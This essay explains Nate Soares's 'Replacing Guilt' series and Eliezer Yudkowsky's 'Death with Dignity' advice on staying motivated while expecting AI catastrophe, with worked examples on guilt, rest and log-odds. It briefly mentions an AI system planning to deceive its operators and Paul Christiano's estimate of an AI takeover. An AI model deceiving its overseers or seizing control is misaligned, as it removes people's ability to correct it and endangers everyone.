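# Nate Soares's "Replacing Guilt" and Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice on working without despair about AI

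## Who wrote the advice, and the problem it answers

"Replacing Guilt" is a series of forty short essays, begun in 2015 by the AI researcher Nate Soares, about how to work hard on large problems without using guilt or duty as motivation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity, has advised people who share that expectation on how to keep working and stay sane, mainly in blog posts from April 2022 and December 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. Neither is a psychologist, and both write mostly from their own experience.

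### The authors and their institute

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was first called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intended, which researchers now call the alignment problem. MIRI's *Our Team* describes him as a decision theorist, someone who studies what it means to choose rationally. He has also written popular introductions to human rationality, through which many readers of his later advice first discovered his work.

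Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI. He wrote most of its "agent foundations" agenda, a mathematical research programme on how an idealised rational machine would reason, and soon became executive director. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nate Soares*, he moved from that post to president in 2023, when Malo Bourgon became chief executive.

Soares was already gloomy about AI before he wrote "Replacing Guilt". In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that he gave only a 5% chance that anyone would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose into double digits for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. It fell again later, as the politics worsened and he came to think less of some of the people he had met. He therefore probably wrote the series during one of his more hopeful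 periods, which may partly explain why its main subject is guilt rather than hopelessness.

In 2017 MIRI began a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. By late 2021 Yudkowsky was calling the situation "incredibly grim" and could see no way out through hard work alone.

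People in the field half-jokingly call the number behind such statements p(doom), meaning a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term had reached the US Senate by 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom). Estimates varied even inside MIRI. When a colleague polled the research staff in about 2021, the five who answered put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five replies are too few to conclude much about the institute as a whole, but they show that people could work there without being as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

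MIRI formally changed course in 2023, making public communication and policy its top priority, ahead of research, and announced the change at the start of 2024. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that it had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about humanity solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI's leaders still thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan they knew of. The staff list on MIRI's *Team* page reflects these priorities. In 2026 it has 21 people below the leadership, of whom seven have "communications" in their job titles, four are technical governance researchers, and four have other research posts.

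In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky made their case to the general public in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary with a blog post of the same title, offering readers a thousand free copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

Expectations of this kind are no longer limited to MIRI. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for the coming year alone. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano meant by a takeover a world in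 which AI systems are in charge and an ordinary person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die, but a takeover in this sense need not mean extinction, so his figures are not quite a p(doom).

### Guilt and despair

Someone who believes all this has a problem of motivation, or rather one of two problems, and they call for different help.

Guilt is the older of the two subjects. The psychologist Chris Moore, interviewed in Dalhousie University's *Book Talk* (2026), defends guilt as a helpful emotion because it pushes people to repair their relationships. In ordinary life the guilt then ends, as when a man who forgot his sister's birthday calls her to apologise and stops feeling bad. Someone who feels guilty about the future of humanity has nobody who can accept an apology, and no amount of work is enough to end the guilt.

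Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of one researcher's work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. About eight billion people are alive, so the year saves 800 lives in expectation (the average over all the ways things might go). Over 2,000 working hours, that is 0.4 lives an hour, so a researcher who spends two and a half hours at the cinema instead of working saves one fewer life in expectation. Counting future generations makes the figure far larger. This calculation gives the researcher no reason to stop working, since it treats the sixtieth hour of the week exactly like the tenth. In practice, tired people do worse work, so rest makes up for the hours it takes, and this does limit how much the researcher should work. But it also makes rest another duty, and a conscientious person can feel guilty about resting too long or not resting well enough.

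Soares wants to remove what he calls guilt-based motivation, which is working to escape or prevent guilt rather than because one wants the result. His opening essay, *Replacing guilt* (2015), posted under the username So8res, gives two examples. Some people watch television for hours, feel terrible about it, and turn the feeling into a burst of work the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop before they are exhausted, so they regularly work until they are worn out. The first group gets too little done and the second perhaps too much, but both work to make a bad feeling go away. Soares considers this unhealthy and inefficient.

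In a later essay, Soares wrote that he had found a use for the pang of guilt a person feels on discovering a mistake, but none for the lingering kind that "drives one to work in fear of it". So although Moore defends guilt, he and Soares disagree less than the title "Replacing Guilt" suggests.

Soares wants to replace guilt with intrinsic motivation, his name for the drive that remains when a person drops the sense of obligation, and which comes from caring about the outcome. Psychologists generally use the term for doing something because the activity is enjoyable or interesting, like playing the piano for fun. Soares's version can also apply to tedious work. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child may do it without enjoyment or a sense of duty, because they want the child to get well.

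Soares thought the guilty habit was especially common among effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and working lives, and then try to do it. Many of them give away a fixed share of their income or choose a career by the good they expect it to do, and a fair number have chosen to work on the risks of AI. Such people would be vulnerable to the habit because the cinema calculation above exaggerates a method they take seriously.

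The same numbers can lead to despair. If one researcher's year of work lowers the risk by one in ten million, then in almost every possible future that year made no difference, because humanity would have survived or died anyway. If p(doom) is 95%, humanity died in most of those futures. Low odds do not by themselves make the effort pointless, since it still saves 800 lives in expectation. But most people keep at a hard task partly because they expect to succeed, and someone who has lost that expectation may see no reason to start.

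The guilty person believes that their effort matters enormously and that they are withholding some of it, while the despairing person believes that no amount of effort will matter. A remedy for one can easily harm the other. A despairing colleague already knows how much is at stake, and reminding a guilty one gives them another reason to work through the weekend. Saying that nobody could have done more may soothe the guilty colleague, but the despairing one hears it as agreement that effort is useless. A person can also suffer from both, because someone who stops working out of despair may well feel guilty about having stopped.

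Burnout is distinct from both guilt and despair, though people often use the word for either. It means lasting exhaustion, detachment from work and loss of effectiveness after prolonged strain. Guilt could plausibly lead to burnout through overwork. Despair can look much like burnout from outside, since a colleague who has stopped answering messages may be worn out or may think answering is futile. But different things help, since a long holiday could cure exhaustion without changing someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom).

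### The essays and the posts

Soares published the essay *Replacing guilt* on his blog, Minding Our Way, on 19 April 2015. He later counted two slightly earlier pieces as preliminaries to the series. The rest followed over what he called, in the last essay, "nearly a year of writing". The essays are short and conversational, with many parables and invented characters, and each gives the reader a way of thinking to try.

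Readers did much to spread the essays. A 213-page paperback, *Replacing Guilt* (2020), came out on 29 March 2020. Gianluca Truda, a podcaster who admired the series, got permission to record it, and the full audiobook by Truda and Soares (2021), *Replacing Guilt*, came out on 25 June 2021. In March 2022 the essays also became a sequence, *Replacing Guilt* (2022), on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of the alignment problem. The table shows how the essays are arranged, with running times calculated from the audiobook's contents list.

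| Part | Essays | Minutes of audio | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminaries | 2 | 17 | How much effort a task deserves; giving up after a lapse |
| 1. Fighting for something | 5 | 45 | Whether it is possible to care about anything beyond oneself |
| 2. Drop your obligations | 3 | 27 | The word "should" |
| 3. Half monkey, half god | 11 | 74 | Rest, failure and self-compassion |
| 4. The dark world | 10 | 93 | Drawing motivation from the bad state of the world |
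| 5. Fire within | 9 | 82 | Attitudes that leave no room for guilt |

Part 1 of "Replacing Guilt" deals with what Soares calls listless guilt, a vague guilt about not doing anything that matters that isn't tied to a particular failure. He asks readers to drop their obligations only after that, because a person who cares about nothing and then drops every duty would have no reason left to act.

Soares comes closest to Yudkowsky's subject in the fourth part, the longest in the audiobook. Its first essay, *Being unable to despair*, opens with a caution that Truda and Soares reproduce in the audiobook's notes. Soares writes that the next few essays assume a reader who buckles down when life gets harder, and that they "might not be helpful" to people inclined to respond with despair. He does offer those people some tips, but the series as a whole is for people who are willing to work and are going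 about it in a way that hurts them.

Yudkowsky has not written a comparable course. His advice is scattered over some years, and much of it comes as answers to other people's questions. The main items, with two public appearances that brought his views to a wider audience, are these:

- **November 2021.** MIRI publishes a discussion in which Yudkowsky answers anonymous questioners about what, if anything, might still help. He already speaks there of trying to "die with more dignity".
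- **1 April 2022.** He announces on the forum LessWrong that MIRI has a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title is an April Fools' joke, and the advice in the post is sincere.
- **February 2023.** He gives a long interview to the podcast *Bankless*. The reception pleasantly surprises MIRI and contributes to its turn towards the public.
- **March 2023.** He calls in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs. This is a policy proposal, with little in it about how to cope.
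- **7 December 2025.** He posts *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, a date that GreaterWrong (2025), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, records. Journalists had been asking how he was coping, some of them by then worried on their own account, and Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, declines to play the tortured soul they seemed to expect.

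## Replacing guilt with other reasons to work

Soares's advice has a rough order, though he doesn't number the steps, because each step leaves a person with a kind of guilt that the next can address. An example from Akash's *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post* can illustrate all of them. Someone starts watching YouTube at 11:30 at night, plans to sleep at midnight, and can't stop when midnight comes. Suppose she is a researcher who watches until 2:30, sleeps through the next morning, and feels terrible about it.

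### Step 1: Make the guilt specific

At first the researcher may feel only that she is wasting her life. Soares links this listless guilt to nihilism, because people who have it tend to believe that nothing they do can matter or that everyone acts only out of selfishness. He therefore starts by trying to persuade them that they can care about things outside their own heads.

Soares asks the reader to imagine a psychologist who offers a dollar for permission to shoot the reader's dog. The psychologist will then erase the reader's memory of the conversation and alter their perceptions so that everything seems exactly as if the dog were alive. Most people refuse, although accepting would give them the same experiences and an extra dollar. They seem to care about the dog, not just about how they feel. A sceptic could reply that they refuse to avoid feeling horrible for a moment, but it is hard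 to see why agreeing would feel horrible to someone who cared only about themselves.

The next step is to find something in the world that one wants to change, even if it is only helping one particular person. Soares then has people ask exactly what they would rather have done with the lost time. "Studying" is too vague, and he wants to know which book and which chapter. Sometimes the guilt then disappears. A person who feels bad the morning after a party may remember that it was for a friend they see once every few years, and that they could not have spent the evening better. The researcher's guilt remains because she wanted to finish analysing an experiment.

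Soares admits that specific guilt often hurts more than vague guilt, so someone who stops here will be worse off than when they began. He suggests that people whose guilt is already specific skip this step.

### Step 2: Turn each "should" into a choice

The researcher now thinks, "I should have gone to bed." Soares objects to this because it leaves her only two options, going to bed or being a bad person. People who think this way treat the alternative as infinitely bad, so they can't weigh it against anything. Someone who feels ill and thinks "I should go to the pharmacy" will go resentfully or stay at home feeling incompetent. If they instead think "if I went to the pharmacy, I'd feel better at work today", they can compare the trip with the illness and reasonably choose either. The researcher might instead think, "If I start watching videos now, I'll probably lose the morning, and the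 analysis will be a day late."

Soares suggests that people test whether they have a real reason for an obligation by imagining that they drop it for good. If the thought brings only relief, he would let the obligation go. More often, part of the person objects, and they have to work out why. "Because I'd be a bad person" doesn't count, since it replaces one obligation with another. If someone says they give to charity so that their friends will think them generous, Soares would have them imagine that the friends will think so whatever they give, and see whether they still want to give. The researcher imagines abandoning the analysis and finds that she minds, because she wants to know whether her method works.

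It is easy to do this badly by swapping "should" for "need to" and thinking the thought has been restated, without considering the alternative. Soares recommends carrying a tally counter to catch each "should" as it comes up. But even an honest restatement may not change what a person does. The researcher can freely decide that she would rather sleep, and then watch videos until half past two. Soares thinks most guilt comes from failures like this.

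### Step 3: Study the failure instead of punishing it

Soares compares guilt to a threat. A man who threatens to break the legs of anyone who steals his food never has to do it if the threat works. If he makes the same threat against anyone who looks at him oddly, he may be fighting every day. Similarly, guilt about kidnapping babies works well, because people who would feel it don't kidnap babies. The researcher feels guilty about videos twice a week, so guilt has failed to deter her. Feeling bad also makes it harder for her to work, which gives her more to feel bad about.

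This argument is a little too quick. Police hand out speeding fines every day, and drivers would probably go faster without them. The researcher's guilt may be keeping her to two bad nights a week instead of four. She can find out by doing what Soares proposes in place of guilt, which is to treat the pattern as an experiment. She writes down her guesses about what sets off the bad nights and tries a remedy. If it fails, she crosses off a guess and tries another. After two weeks of notes, she sees that the bad nights follow days when she worked through dinner.

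Some patterns aren't worth the trouble of fixing. Soares points out that losing five minutes a day adds up to thirty hours a year, and that a person may still have better things to do than save them. If the researcher loses three hours on each of two mornings a week, she loses about 300 hours over fifty weeks, which is clearly worth some effort to prevent.

A person who works without guilt can still learn from the sharp pang of discovering a mistake. Soares had once expected to meet a girlfriend at about 21:00, but he came home at 23:00 and found her sitting worried on the bed. He saw at once that a slightly awkward phone call would have spared her two hours of anxiety, and that moment was enough to teach him the lesson.

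### Step 4: Find the earlier decision

Soares (2015) argues in *Where coulds go* that the real decision comes before stopping takes willpower, though people usually blame themselves for the later moment when they failed to stop. Someone shouting at an irritating acquaintance may be too furious to hold back, but they could have left the room five minutes earlier. Soares does not expect to be able to stop in the middle of a good book, so he treats reading one as a single action that takes five to twenty hours and decides whether to start on that basis.

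At 11:30 the researcher thinks she is choosing to watch half an hour of videos, but judging by her record, she is choosing three hours and a lost morning. She would probably decline if she saw it that way. Soares would have her look at what happens an hour, five minutes, and one minute before she starts. She notices that she always has her laptop in bed, and begins leaving it in the kitchen at eleven.

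He also suggests promising oneself never to use willpower to escape such a situation, so that the earlier decision feels as serious as it is. This could backfire. According to Akash, the advice in one of the preliminary essays for people who have missed a midnight bedtime is to go to bed at 12:15 instead of giving up on the night. Someone who kept the promise strictly could not follow that advice. It seems safer to plan at 11:30 as if one will have no willpower, and then use whatever willpower one has at 12:15.

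### Step 5: Give rest its own time

Soares used to think of his work as a list he would one day finish, after which he could rest. Every new email or bug felt like an injury because it delayed that rest. In "Rest in motion" he gives up on finishing the list. Clothes keep wearing out and code keeps needing repairs, so he thinks of his life as endless streams of chores, paid work, learning and rest. A person decides how wide each stream should be and then stops agonising over individual tasks. Soares compares this to a family short of money settling on a food budget once instead of suffering over every item in the shop.

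This helps explain the researcher's notes. On the days when she worked through dinner, the videos were her first rest, because she had been putting off rest until her work was done, and it never was. Watching them from nine until half past ten may help her more than banning the laptop, because it would give her the rest she was missing when she turned to them at midnight.

Soares's ideal pace is the fastest a person can sustain. Nobody knows exactly how fast that is, so a guilty person can always suspect that they should be going a little faster. He also believes that almost everyone finds inactivity boring. That may be true of people in good health, but an exhausted person may want to do very little for weeks, and shouldn't conclude that they have arranged their streams badly.

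### What supplies the drive instead

The researcher now sleeps better, but she has also lost one of her reasons for working. To replace guilt, Soares starts by looking at what is wrong with the world without softening it. He calls the softening "tolerification", which Akash explains as describing something awful in a way that makes it easier to handle, such as by adding that it isn't your responsibility. People who pass a beggar may look away, make an excuse or blame a political party. Others feel guilty, and Soares thinks guilt can also be a way to cut short the pain of seeing someone suffer. He suggests staying with the pain and turning it into resolve to change a world where this happens, even if it is right to walk on and spend the money where it helps more people.

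Soares considers guilt the right response when a person wants to help others but does nothing about it.

Much of Soares's own drive comes from what he calls defiance. He illustrates it with a child who is told to finish the broccoli and never considers giving in, only when and how to fight back. Soares recommends the same reflex towards bad states of the world, such as the fact that people die, but usually not towards people.

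It isn't obvious why seeing suffering should produce resolve in someone who has so far responded with guilt. Guilt is a judgement about oneself, while resolve is directed at the problem, so the switch may be a relief. But Soares offers little evidence that other people can make it, beyond his own example. Some of his friends looked at the same problems and despaired. He answers that a dead, empty universe would not make anyone despair, so despair is a sign that there is something worth saving. This is a good reply to someone who thinks nothing matters, but it is less helpful to someone who thinks that a great deal matters and that they can't save it.

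A person who looks at the world this way will often face only bad options. In Soares's example, Eve's manager tells her at the last minute to get up at five and staff an event in another town, and she will lose her job if she refuses. Eve will probably spend the evening complaining. Her frustration may be useful for a while if it drives her to look for a third option or ask for help. Once she has run out of alternatives, Soares would have her stop comparing her remaining options with what she deserves, pick the better one, and not suffer over it.

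Few people can stop suffering because someone tells them to, so he also suggests treating the situation as hypothetical. In a hypothetical world where a million people will die of preventable diseases whatever you do, you would save as many of the others as you could. The researcher can use the same trick on a smaller scale when she relapses and wakes at ten. She can do two tired hours of analysis before lunch or give up on the day, and the two hours are the better choice even though neither is the morning she wanted.

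None of this requires her to be gloomy. In "Detach the grim-o-meter", Soares imagines that people carry an internal gauge of grimness and try to match it to the state of the world. The gauge has perhaps seven to twelve settings and the world has billions of people, so anyone who matched it to all their troubles would feel as grim as possible all the time. Soares would set it by the work in front of him, higher when the work gets hard and lower when he has a chance to rest. A film detective may grow steadily grimmer until the kidnapped child is safe, but Soares, like Yudkowsky later, sees no need to act out a story's clichés. The researcher can concentrate hard on her analysis and then enjoy a picnic, without becoming any more optimistic about AI.

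### Whether some people need their guilt

People have told Soares that they would do horrible things if they had no guilt. He finds this about as unlikely as the claim that people would do so if they stopped believing in God, because they would still have their reasons for behaving decently. He also doesn't object to guilt that keeps someone from ever punching a stranger.

*Coping with shame* (Brennan, 2026) credits Soares with this account of guilt and uses it to argue that some people should feel more shame. Brennan's example is the head teacher of a Buddhist monastery, whose residents write short stories about his teaching, which he edits before they appear online. Brennan would be mortified to ask for such stories and thinks the teacher should be too. Brennan, however, feels guilt and shame every day, often about real faults such as chronic lateness, but is still late. Friends may need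 an apology to know that Brennan cares about them, but further self-punishment doesn't help them. So the advice to drop guilt would help Brennan but might make the teacher worse. Soares cannot choose his readers, and people who already feel too little shame may especially welcome the advice.

*The missing mood about EA guilt*, an essay on effective altruism, defends guilt even in people who already work hard. The writer reports working well over forty hours a week out of moral obligation, and expects they would have chosen an easier career if they had felt less of it. The essay compares a guilty altruist with a Catholic priest who feels guilty about lust. A friend could help the priest keep his vows or argue that Catholicism is false, but it would be strange to leave his faith unchallenged and simply advise him to stop thinking in terms of "should". Similarly, someone who wants to talk altruists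 out of their guilt ought to argue that their morality is mistaken.

This is a serious objection to the second step. Soares assumes that beneath every "should" worth keeping is something the person wants. But for this writer, the obligation itself seems to be the reason to work, and without it they might not have enough reason to stay in a demanding job. Soares would probably say he can't help them, since he accepts that his method fails for people who think their guilt is useful. He thinks such people are mistaken, because in his experience people driven by fear of guilt get no more done than people who want the result, and often less. But he can't tell from that experience what this writer would do without guilt.

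### Three broken motivation systems

Three people had told Soares that he had broken their motivation by the time he wrote "Residing in the mortal realm", the last essay of the third part. One could no longer care as much about their work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and the third could no longer use guilt to motivate themselves. Soares answered that this was partly what he intended. He thought guilt does harm in the long run, and he still had to supply a replacement for it, which would take up the next part of the series.

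The answer works well for the third person, who had lost the guilt that Soares set out to remove. It is much less reassuring for the first, because Soares's alternative depends entirely on caring about the outcome, and a reader who cares less than before has lost the motive that was supposed to replace guilt.

Timing may have been part of the trouble. "Where coulds go" came out on 17 August 2015, four months after the opening essay, and the fourth part had still not begun. The original readers therefore had months to give up their old motives before they read much about new ones, although Soares had tried in the first part to give them something to care about. People who read the series now can read the fourth part before they give up any old motives. They could also keep some deadlines and promises to colleagues while they find out how much work they want to do without guilt.

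Soares returns to the problem in "Recklessness", near the end of the series. He imagines a reader who has got rid of their guilt and is now content to let the days slip by, though a small part of them protests. He tells this reader to push on and find a new source of drive rather than retreat to guilt, arguing that people "are not made of glass". He adds that anyone in a particularly fragile state should consider ignoring the essay. That caution is sensible, though people may not know how fragile they are until they have tried to push on.

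### Overwork and desperation

"Working yourself ragged is not a virtue" draws on Soares's years as a programmer. Some of his colleagues would stay late on a Friday, believing that one big effort would put the project back on schedule. It never did, and they were soon staying late again. Soares compares them to runners who begin a marathon with a sprint and then feel bad about slowing down. The aim is to get as much important work done as possible over the long run, and burnout reduces the total. He doesn't set a limit of forty hours a week, but he wants people to stop well before they are exhausted.

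The late essays sound very different. Akash summarises "Desperation" as being about fighting for something with everything you have. In "Recklessness", Soares recalls the students who came to him for advice when he ran an entrepreneurship club. The naive ones failed for the obvious reasons, but he thought the competent ones failed because they knew how poor their odds were and so never became absorbed enough to work feverishly for fourteen hours a day. He tells readers to commit fully to the best path they can see until a better one appears. They should try not to break anything vital, but fix it and keep moving if they do.

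Soares's example of commitment is working fourteen hours a day, which is 98 hours a week. Someone who already overworks out of guilt could easily take this as permission to do what the earlier essay warned against, with a nobler excuse. Soares does call desperation, recklessness and defiance "dubious" virtues, and he reminds readers that many people need more caution, not less. A reader could reconcile the essays by being reckless about which project to take on and how much of their life to rearrange for it, while still following the earlier essay's advice on pace. This is probably the best way to use them, but it isn't quite what Soares wrote, since his example is about long hours. "Fix it and keep moving" is also poor advice about burnout, which can take away the energy a person needs to fix it.

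*The virtue of determination* says that none of these three moods quite works for its writer, who relies on determination instead. Part of this is a steady push towards what one cares about, and part is the company of other people who are trying. It sounds more sustainable, and the essay compares it to "rest in motion". But the essay also quotes Bruce Lee with approval on exceeding your limits even if it kills you, so determination is no safeguard against overwork.

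Soares is right that a person can commit fully to a project without believing it will succeed, but he goes too far when he asks what the odds have to do with commitment. In his essay on overwork, he says that effort has downsides and that people should exert it only to get better outcomes. How much an extra hour of work improves the outcome depends partly on whether the project can work at all, so the odds matter when someone is deciding how much sleep to give up for it.

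## Working on a problem you expect to lose

The researcher with the late-night videos wanted her analysis to succeed, and it might well have. Yudkowsky wrote his "Death with Dignity" post of 1 April 2022 for people who want humanity to survive AI but think it almost certainly won't. They may care about the outcome as much as Soares could ask and still struggle to start work.

Yudkowsky explains the difficulty with a curve of humanity's chance of survival against progress on the problem, which looks roughly like a stretched S. In the middle, a little progress raises the chance a lot. At the bottom left, where he thinks humanity is, the curve is almost flat, and he writes that doubling the chance takes it only "from 0% to 0%". So someone who judges their work by whether it will save the world sees no result from even a very good year.

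*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short restatement of Yudkowsky's post, lists three ways people could stay motivated when survival seems unlikely. They could change their psychology so that tiny chances motivate them, which has rarely worked. They could persuade themselves that survival is likely. Or, as Yudkowsky proposes, they could change their goal from ensuring humanity's survival to raising the log odds of it. He calls a unit of that progress dignity.

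One of Yudkowsky's examples is Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expects Olah's work to produce, at best, a speculative warning that an AI system may be planning to deceive its operators, and he expects managers to find reasons to ignore it. He still thinks humanity would die with more dignity if someone had given that warning than if no one had tried.

A MIRI colleague later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the only jokes were the title and the final exchange, in which Yudkowsky assures a worried questioner that the whole thing is an April Fools' joke. The zeros loosely meant very small numbers. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and its staff did not have to think in terms of dignity. Some readers were still confused, and the final exchange is an odd ending for a post that argues against comforting people with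 lies.

### What a bit is worth

The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. A 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 999, or a chance of about 0.2%. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and doubling those gives 2 to 1, or about 67%. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Starting chance | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
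|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Gaining one bit of log odds, which doubles the odds, adds about 170 times as much probability at 50% as at 0.1%. An obvious objection is that measuring progress in log odds hides where effort does the most good, because it counts both gains equally.

The small gain from an early bit can understate its value, though. Ten bits raise the chance from 0.1% to just over 50%. The first adds a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds nearly 17, but if any one of them were missing, the chance would reach only about 34%. So an early contribution can be worth as much as the last one, provided the others arrive. Yudkowsky doesn't expect them to, and predicts that a handful of projects will add a few bits, followed by more bad news and then everyone's death.

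The objection is stronger when someone is deciding how hard to work. A person who only counted bits would have no reason to make a special effort when the odds of survival were close to even. But Yudkowsky writes that he fought hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, and knowingly burned himself out to some degree, because effort changes the chance of survival more where the curve is steep. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard and thought he could be kind to himself. He seems to decide how hard to work based on probability, and to count bits to stay motivated.

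Comparing projects in bits is harmless when the starting chance of survival is known, because the project that adds more bits also adds more probability. It can mislead someone who is unsure of that chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives 90% to a gloomy view on which the chance of survival is 0.1%, and 10% to a hopeful view on which it is 50%. One project would add a bit only if the gloomy view is right, and another only if the hopeful view is right. On average, the gloomy project adds nine times as many bits, but it raises the overall chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the hopeful one raises it by about 1.7. The researcher can avoid the mistake by calculating the overall chance before converting it into bits.

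A commenter on the post found a similar problem. Someone who averages bits will prefer a certain 0.5% chance of survival to an even gamble between 0.1% and 1%, although the gamble gives 0.55% overall. They may also avoid learning how likely survival is, since the news could lower their average. Someone replied in the same discussion that bits are a good guide only in the short run. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, and similarly, people should look for gains that build on one another. Over the long run, they should still try to maximize the probability of survival itself. This is a sensible reading of the proposal, and it makes dignity a way to stay motivated rather than a complete theory of what to do.

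### Two mistakes of desperate people

Yudkowsky also warns people against assuming whatever would make their plan work. Suppose a researcher's scheme can succeed only if AI progress stalls for twenty years. She may reason that everyone will die if it doesn't stall, so she loses nothing by assuming that it will. Yudkowsky answers that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If each has a 20% chance of being true, after four she is planning for a world that has a one in 625 chance of being the real one, and she probably hasn't kept count.

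Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because something goes unexpectedly well and some people are in a position to use it. People can only be in that position if they have kept track of their real situation. It is also much more likely that some lucky surprise will happen than that the particular one someone's plan depends on will happen.

He also argues that plans in an unfamiliar field usually work less well than expected. If a plan looks certain to succeed even to him, he gives it perhaps a 50% chance, and if it looks 40% likely, he gives it none. He offers no data for these figures, and taken literally they would rule out almost everything worth trying. But he defends MIRI's failed research because nobody could have known beforehand that it would fail. He seems to accept long shots as long as the people working on them remember how unlikely they are to succeed.

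The other mistake is to break ethical rules because the stakes are high. One of the post's imaginary questioners suggests lying about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and raise money. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they won't be able to organise anyone when a real opportunity comes. He thinks some people naturally see such side effects when they calculate consequences, but he tells those who count only the direct benefit to stop calculating and trust their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

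Yudkowsky adds that breaking the rules won't save the world anyway: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because he says he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world. It therefore depends on his judgement that no such act exists, and a more hopeful person might judge differently. One commenter wanted to break the rules for even a one-in-a-hundred-thousand improvement in the odds. Another replied that most people misjudge gains that small, and often do harm where they expected to help. That reply is a better argument than Yudkowsky's because it applies however hopeful a person is.

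People following this advice can still express their distress. Yudkowsky wants them to break down in private or with a trusted friend rather than in the street, where they would make everyone who shares their belief look unable to control themselves. He also doesn't want them to pretend that everything is fine.

### Dignity or outs

The commenter AI_WAIFU rejected the dignity framing regardless of the odds, writing that "on an emotional level, it's tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight harder for a future they wanted to live in than for dignity. If humanity survived, they did not want to look back on a time when dignity had become their goal.

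Another commenter defended the post by imagining someone who devotes their life to building a time machine because it would be so valuable, and who refuses to give up as the evidence against time travel builds up. That person would do better to work on something possible, such as a flying car. The example explains why people should lower their expectations, but AI_WAIFU was objecting to the effect of the word "dignity" on people's motivation. Yudkowsky's definition supports AI_WAIFU on that point. If thinking about dignity makes someone work less well, it lowers humanity's log odds of survival, and that person should stop thinking about it.

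Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, kept Yudkowsky's strategy but renamed it. To most people, "dying with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. Ladish took the new name, "playing to your outs", from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, after a discussion with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix. A player who is far behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage. A better strategy is to identify the unlikely draws that could still win the game, called outs, and play so as to be ready for them. Good players do this without deceiving themselves about their chances, and they stop trying to win only when the game is over. Ladish also wanted to keep some hope, and found that thinking about a wonderful future helped him get up in the morning.

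This could easily become an excuse for the convenient assumptions that Yudkowsky warns against. Ladish answers that people with no outs should look for some instead of pretending that the nearest thing is one. He does think it's reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan while the other parts look unlikely. Suppose a plan needs four independent things to go right, each with a 30% chance, so the plan has about a 0.8% chance of working. Someone who raises one of them to 60% doubles the plan's chance, a gain of about one bit, without having to assume that the other three will happen.

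Commenters objected that a *Magic* player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows what might save humanity. People playing to the outs they can think of may ruin outs they never noticed. One commenter argued that if an out might be "things turn out less badly than I expect", keeping a generally strong position is better than betting everything on one card. Another imagined a hundred people following the slogan separately and getting in one another's way. Ladish admitted that he knew of no outs himself and was working on things an out might require, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommends.

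The most worrying objection was that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to find than one that works, so a few reckless readers would be enough to outweigh the good done by the rest. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, since the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

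One commenter defended dignity as a guide because it is easier to see than a change in the chance of survival. If two plans both seem to leave humanity with a 0% chance, a person may still see that one is more dignified and choose it. This is useful if the plans that seem more dignified to them also tend to have better odds. But people also admire noble gestures that achieve nothing, so it helps to ask how the more dignified plan could improve the chance of survival.

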